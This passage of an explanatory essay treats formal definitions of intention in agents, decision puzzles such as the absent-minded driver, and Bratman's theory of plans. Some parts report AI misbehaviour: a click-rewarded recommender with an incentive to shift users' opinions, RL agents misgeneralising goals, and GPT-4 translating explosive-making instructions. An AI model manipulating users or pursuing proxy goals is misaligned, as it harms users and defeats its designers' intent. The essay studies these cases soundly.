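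The minimality condition can also exclude an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10, the job they will bring at another 10, and the effort of studying at −1, so studying is worth 19 in total. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Under the definition, she therefore intends to get the grades but not the job, although the job alone would have been reason enough to study. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition has the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. That variable and the job then form a minimal set, and she intends both. Her intention to get a job then depends on whether we list her feelings separately from her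 grades, which is awkward.

### Instrumental goals

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already defined a related concept for the same kind of model in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if being able to control that variable separately from the other effects of its decision would change the agent's utility. In their example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. A system rewarded for clicks may therefore have an incentive to change people's opinions.

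Ward and colleagues prove that the same condition on the causal graph applies to both notions. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Conversely, for any graph with such a chain, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. Designers can therefore keep a system from intending to change opinions, whatever policy it learns, by rewarding it on a measure that changes in opinion cannot affect.

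The graph shows only that an intention is possible. The animal's footprints lie on such a chain because they bring the fox. The animal has an incentive to control them, since it would gain 3 by making none. But this is an incentive to prevent the footprints, and the animal doesn't leave A in order to make them.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition that, unlike the first, doesn't require knowing the agent's utility or beliefs. In this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed, subject to the same minimality conditions. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

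They apply this version to earlier results from the game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for getting the coin, which was at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. It headed for the end even when the coin was right in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They contrast it with an agent from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level and then collected coins wherever they were. This agent changed its route when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

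How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to its intention. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Changing the coin's position is more informative, but it isn't quite the test in the definition, because even when the coin is in front of the agent and easy to get, the agent still has to take it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every minimal set of outcomes, so their result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

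Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how a means can come to resemble an end. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned them nothing. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped once it had enough.

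For language models, Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt that made an outcome certain:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical help.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.
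- Told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first hinted at monkeys and then, once the user had said the word, at the banana.
- It translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4.

Taken at face value, the last result means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A prompt that mentions C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would be a useful control. If GPT-4 refused that too, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal. The paper gives single exchanges and does not report how often each pattern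 recurred, so they illustrate the method more than they measure GPT-4.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether a harm counts as a means can depend on the choice of variables in the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends only the hit. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. The formal definition makes the choice of variables explicit but gives no rule for choosing them. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that what counts as intending or wanting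 something is open to negotiation.

Moral judgements can enter through the reference policies. Experiments by Joshua Knobe show that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man saves one person instead of two because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends only the rescue. He also intends to protect his shoes if we add saving the two, which he ought to have done, to the comparison.

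Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. If Louis plans to kill his uncle but accidentally runs over a pedestrian on the way, and the pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, he did not intend that death. Intention depends on the agent's utility too, which a policy does not determine. One of the shaped rewards that fit "leave A, stay at B" gives the animal 18 for walking to B and nothing for eating nuts. With that reward, eating the nuts does not affect the animal's utility, so it cannot intend to eat them. Offering nuts at A would distinguish this animal from one rewarded for eating nuts, provided the animal could adapt.

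An animal with only a stored policy would leave A whatever we guaranteed, so by the behavioural version of the definition it intends nothing. But an animal with a large enough table could have a suitable entry for every guarantee and pass the test without reasoning about any of them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and applies it to an algorithm's design by checking whether causing an outcome is the reason for its architecture. This may reveal what the designers were trying to achieve, but the algorithm need not have the same aim.

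Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even an agent that only looks up its actions can have intentions, if we consider it together with the environment it learned in. Training made those actions more likely because they led to reward, and they compare this to acting on a desire and a belief. They concede that the comparison may stretch the notion of belief too far.

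They also suggest a test for agents that have value estimates, based on disappointment. Suppose the animal at B expects a return of 20 and finds no nuts for one step. It receives 0 and still expects 20 from the next step on, so its new estimate is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, a shortfall of 2. If the footprints were missing instead, there would be no shortfall. The test can distinguish nuts from footprints without any planning, but it doesn't work for an animal whose policy consists only of "leave" and "stay", because that animal has no value estimate.

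## Choosing a whole policy and choosing each act

An agent can choose a whole policy in advance or choose each act when the time comes. For the animal with two feeding sites, both methods lead to the same actions. "Leave A, stay at B" is the best policy to adopt at the start, and the action it prescribes at each site is also the best one to take on arrival.

The same holds for any optimal policy in a Markov decision process that the agent fully observes, if the discount factor is constant. Suppose such a policy takes the agent to a state where a different course of action would bring a higher return. We could have written that course into the policy at the start. The agent would reach the state as before and do better from then on, so the original policy was not optimal after all. (This covers only states the agent reaches. An optimal policy can have a bad entry for a state it never visits.)

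The argument relies on three conditions:

- The agent ranks the possible futures from a state in the same order before it arrives and once it is there. A constant discount factor ensures this, because the delay shrinks all of them in the same proportion.
- The agent can change what it does in that state without changing what it does anywhere else.
- Nothing that happens earlier depends on what the agent would do there.

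### Preferences that shift

Suppose the animal counts today's food in full, but counts everything later at half its usual discounted worth. Each step takes a day, and the animal starts at A:

| Plan | Worth today |
|---|---|
| Leave now | 9 |
| Stay today, leave tomorrow | 9.1 |
| Stay for two days, then leave | 8.74 |
| Stay forever | 5.5 |

The animal stays today and plans to leave tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same numbers, so it stays again and never leaves. This is worth 5.5, although the animal could have had 9.1 by sticking to its first plan.

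### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a conflict that arises even though the agent's preferences stay the same. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

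The driver's policy can depend only on being "at an exit", so it has a single entry for two different places. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3.

Now suppose he adopts this policy and comes to an exit. Over many journeys he reaches the first exit every time and the second two thirds of the time, so three fifths of his visits are to the first. He should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit. If he treats his choice of $p$ as fixing what he does at this exit and at any later one, his expected payoff is

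$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He seems to have a reason to change his policy, although he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

If he always acted on this reasoning, he would switch to 1/3 at the first exit on every journey, and his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1. The calculation goes wrong because the 0.4 chance that he has already passed the first exit is based on his following the old policy there.

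Adjusting the belief does not help. With $p = 1/3$, the probability of being at the first exit is 0.75, and the best choice becomes 1/2. Further adjustments settle at $p = 4/9$, the only policy the driver would not want to revise by this method. Its expected payoff is about 1.19.

### Control over one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that they conflict. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given.

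Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever he does now. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so exiting has an expected value of $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. If he continues, he gets an expected $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2$ from the first exit and 1 from the second, so continuing also has an expected value of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. Since both acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

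The two values match because the driver weighs the same gains and losses when he plans as when he acts. Continuing instead of exiting gains $4 - 3p$ at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. When he plans at the bar, he weights the second exit by $p$, because he reaches it on that share of journeys. When he is at an exit, he weights the first and second exits in the same ratio, 1 to $p$, because those are his relative beliefs about where he is. In both cases, the gains and losses balance when $4 - 3p = 3p$, so $p = 2/3$. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that the best policy in advance always passes this test.

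A bad policy can also pass the test. If the payoffs were 1, 0 and 3, a driver who always exited would get 1, and continuing once would get him 0, so he would have no reason to change any single act. Yet always continuing would get him 3. In the original problem, no policy passes the test unless the driver can choose at random. If he must either always exit or always continue, the other act looks better whichever policy he has.

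In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the driver may control only his choice at the present exit, but see no reason to treat this as the only correct view. They ask why he should treat a change of mind now as a single event when he will face identical circumstances later.

Their question is fair, but it also applies to the past. If the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at the next exit, it would have done so at the previous one. He should then choose one probability for all the exits, as he did in the bar, and the best one is 2/3. A LessWrong forum post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, recommends this approach, in which he remembers or recomputes the best plan and carries it out. So 2/3 is right whether he controls one exit or both. The conflict arises only if his choice determines what he does at later exits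 but not at earlier ones.

That could happen if he could leave himself a note, but Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how the problem is modelled. In his alternative, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, two agents are equally likely to act first, and neither controls the other. If both must behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gives an average payoff of 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve, so the game differs slightly from the original problem.

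### Why the journey seems worth more at an exit

The driver values his journey at 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit. The difference comes from counting visits instead of journeys, and is not another inconsistency. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) illustrates this with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that she cannot tell apart. For $30 she can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both.

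Before the trip, the chance of winning is 1/4, so she expects to lose $5 on a ticket. At an intersection, the chance is 1/3, so she expects to gain about $3.33. She should therefore refuse a ticket at the start and buy one at every intersection. This policy earns her an average profit of $5 a journey, because she buys two tickets on the journeys where she may win and only one when the car leaves at the first intersection. Choosing a whole policy and choosing each act separately lead to the same decisions, even though her estimate of the chance changes without any new information.

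If the driver instead counted journeys, dividing each one's probability equally among the exits he reached, he would believe with probability 2/3 that he was at the first exit. Continuing would then look better than exiting, so plan and act would no longer agree. Piccione and Rubinstein find this way of forming beliefs reasonable, but show that it can lead someone to accept bets that lose money on average.

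### Plans that resist reconsideration

People also settle matters in advance even when they could choose each act correctly later. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons: deliberation takes time and effort, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities.

For example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He cannot take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet a friend then, so he compares a taxi with a bus. His plans determine which questions he still has to answer and which options he can ignore.

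They can do this only if he does not keep reopening them. Suppose someone on the way to the theatre learns of a concert nearby. If the play is worth 10 to her and the concert 11, but the effort of reconsidering would take away 2, she does better to keep to her plan. But she can't work this out each time without making much of that effort. Bratman therefore thinks people mostly rely on habits, and that keeping a plan out of habit is reasonable if the habit serves the person's desires well enough in the long run. Such habits also make people more reliable. A friend is more willing to arrange lunch with someone who doesn't cancel whenever something slightly better comes up.

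None of this matters to the animal in the original example, since it loses nothing by thinking again and would reach the same answer. How firm a plan should be also depends on the agent's surroundings. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman puts too much weight on resistance to change, and that plans need to be flexible where conditions are unstable.

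Programmers who build artificial agents on Bratman's theory need an explicit rule for when to reconsider a plan. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no computation. In the theatre example, this might be the price of the concert, which the agent can see at a glance on a poster.

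### Personal policies and mappings from states to actions

Bratman also uses the word "policy", but for a kind of intention. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, explains it as an open-ended plan to do a certain thing in cases that fit a certain description. A commuter who has decided to take the bus whenever it rains has a policy in this sense. Her decision differs from a mapping from states to actions in several ways:

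- It applies only when it rains, and leaves her to work out which bus to take. A mapping covers every state and leaves nothing to work out.
- She has adopted it and needs a special reason to drop it. An animal can have a mapping that it inherited and never decided on.
- She can break it. If she is late one wet morning and cycles, she has gone against her policy. A mapping that describes what she actually does just has the entry "late and raining: cycle".

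Some personal policies determine what counts as a reason without selecting an act. In one of Millgram's examples, a hiring committee decides to give great weight to candidates' areas of research and none to their rank, but it still has to compare the candidates.

A mapping can still describe someone who has personal policies if the state includes those policies. The commuter's mapping would then have one entry for rain when she has resolved to take the bus and another for rain when she has not.

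### Resolute choice

If a person follows a policy because of its benefits, it is unclear why she should follow it when she can see that breaking it would be better. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this objection against rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Suppose someone has made a promise to a dying man on a desert island, and breaking it would do the most good. Smart says that keeping it just because promise-keeping is a good rule would be "superstitious rule-worship".

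Bratman accepts the point. If someone finds it obvious that reconsidering her plan would be worthwhile, and she has no reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider, however useful her habit of not reconsidering is. His defence of such habits covers only less obvious cases.

Edward McClennen goes further and defends what he calls resolute choice. His main example comes from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her ill but do no lasting harm. In McClennen's version, a machine also checks whether she is capable of carrying out the intention. If she passes, she gets the money in the morning, before she has to drink anything.

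Suppose the money is worth 100 to her and the illness −1. Being someone who will drink is then worth 99, and being someone who won't is worth 0. But in the afternoon, drinking is worth −1, because she either has the money already or will never get it. Here the earlier reward depends on what she would do later. But in a Markov decision process, reward depends only on states and actions, so nobody can earn it just by having a certain policy.

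McClennen thinks she should form the intention and then drink, because a general policy of following through brings benefits she could not get otherwise. He compares following through to coordination between her present and future selves, which Bratman already accepts as a reason for stable plans. Bratman replies that in the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking is silly, so his defence of stable plans doesn't apply.

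Being resolute pays in this example, but that does not settle whether drinking is rational. If the billionaire paid people for being disposed to lose their tempers, that disposition would pay too, but losing one's temper might still be irrational. McClennen can answer that a theory of rationality should not leave its followers predictably poorer. Bratman has to accept that his position costs a million dollars in this case.

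The absent-minded driver doesn't need such resolve to keep to his plan, because at a probability of 2/3, exiting and continuing are equally good. The animal that keeps putting off its walk is more like the person with the toxin, because to keep to its plan it has to act against what it prefers at the time.

Bratman suggests that McClennen may be right about artificial planners. A designer can install whichever strategy works best in the long run, and never has to make the afternoon choice. But a system that also evaluates its own habits would seem to face Smart's objection, just as a person does.

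### The challenge from reinforcement learning

In *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), Chandra Sripada questions how much intentions explain about what people do. *Beyond Deliberation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of philosophers and psychologists, summarises Sripada's view as the claim that people consult stored values at each decision and that intentions explain little. In the slides of a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada identifies these values with the value estimates of reinforcement learning, and treats deliberation, planning and self-control as capacities that arise from the same system. On this view, a person keeps working on a long project because what they value stays much the same from day to day.

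*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, another abstract for the conference, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. It argues that this undermines two of Bratman's claims: that forming an intention ends deliberation before planning begins, and that it moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. An agent that simulates sequences of actions chooses ends and means together. For example, the animal at A cannot calculate the value of leaving without considering what it will do at B.

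This is a good objection to a strict division between choosing ends and choosing means. But Bratman's plans are lasting states, whereas the abstract's definition concerns a process. Once a simulation has ended, something still has to preserve its result until the time to act. Bratman's traveller also decides to fly on Sunday without simulating every taxi and bus first. He works out the rest later because he cannot consider everything at once.

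A third abstract, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, defends lasting intentions. It considers someone who has to do something burdensome before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk of never doing it. People in this situation can plan to act early and then do so. The abstract argues that three explanations of this from reinforcement learning are unsatisfactory: that acting early shows the action was not really burdensome, that the person calculates the risk of delay, and that she has simulated the early action often enough to treat it as a unit.

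An invented example shows when an intention would help. Suppose the task has a benefit of 10 on Friday and a burden of 1 on the day she does it, and each day's delay carries a 5% risk that she never does it. Without discounting, doing it on Monday is worth 9 and waiting until Tuesday is worth 8.55, so she does it on Monday and needs no intention. Now suppose she counts everything after today at half its worth. On Sunday she still prefers Monday to Tuesday, by 4.5 to 4.28. But on Monday the burden is immediate and counts in full, so doing the task now is worth 4 while waiting until Tuesday is worth 4.28, and she puts it off. If she had stored Sunday's decision and did not reconsider it, she would do the task on Monday.

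The second explanation can also work here. If she foresees that she will keep putting the task off until Thursday, waiting is worth only 3.86, so she does it on Monday. But if the risk is 3% a day, waiting until Thursday is worth 4.11, so she puts it off even though she predicts her own behaviour correctly. The case for lasting intentions is therefore strongest where preferences shift and delay is not very risky.

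*Beyond Deliberation* proposes combining the two views. It accepts that values guide many decisions, but argues that an intention also removes options before the person evaluates them. Values alone could not do this, because the person might value an excluded option highly if she considered it. An intention can change without being reconsidered. Someone who has decided on a career may find months later that it no longer appeals to her, because her memory has gradually changed the values and feelings attached to it. Her intention may also become less specific, from wanting one particular job to wanting a certain kind of career. A similar job elsewhere, which she would once have ruled out, then becomes an option.
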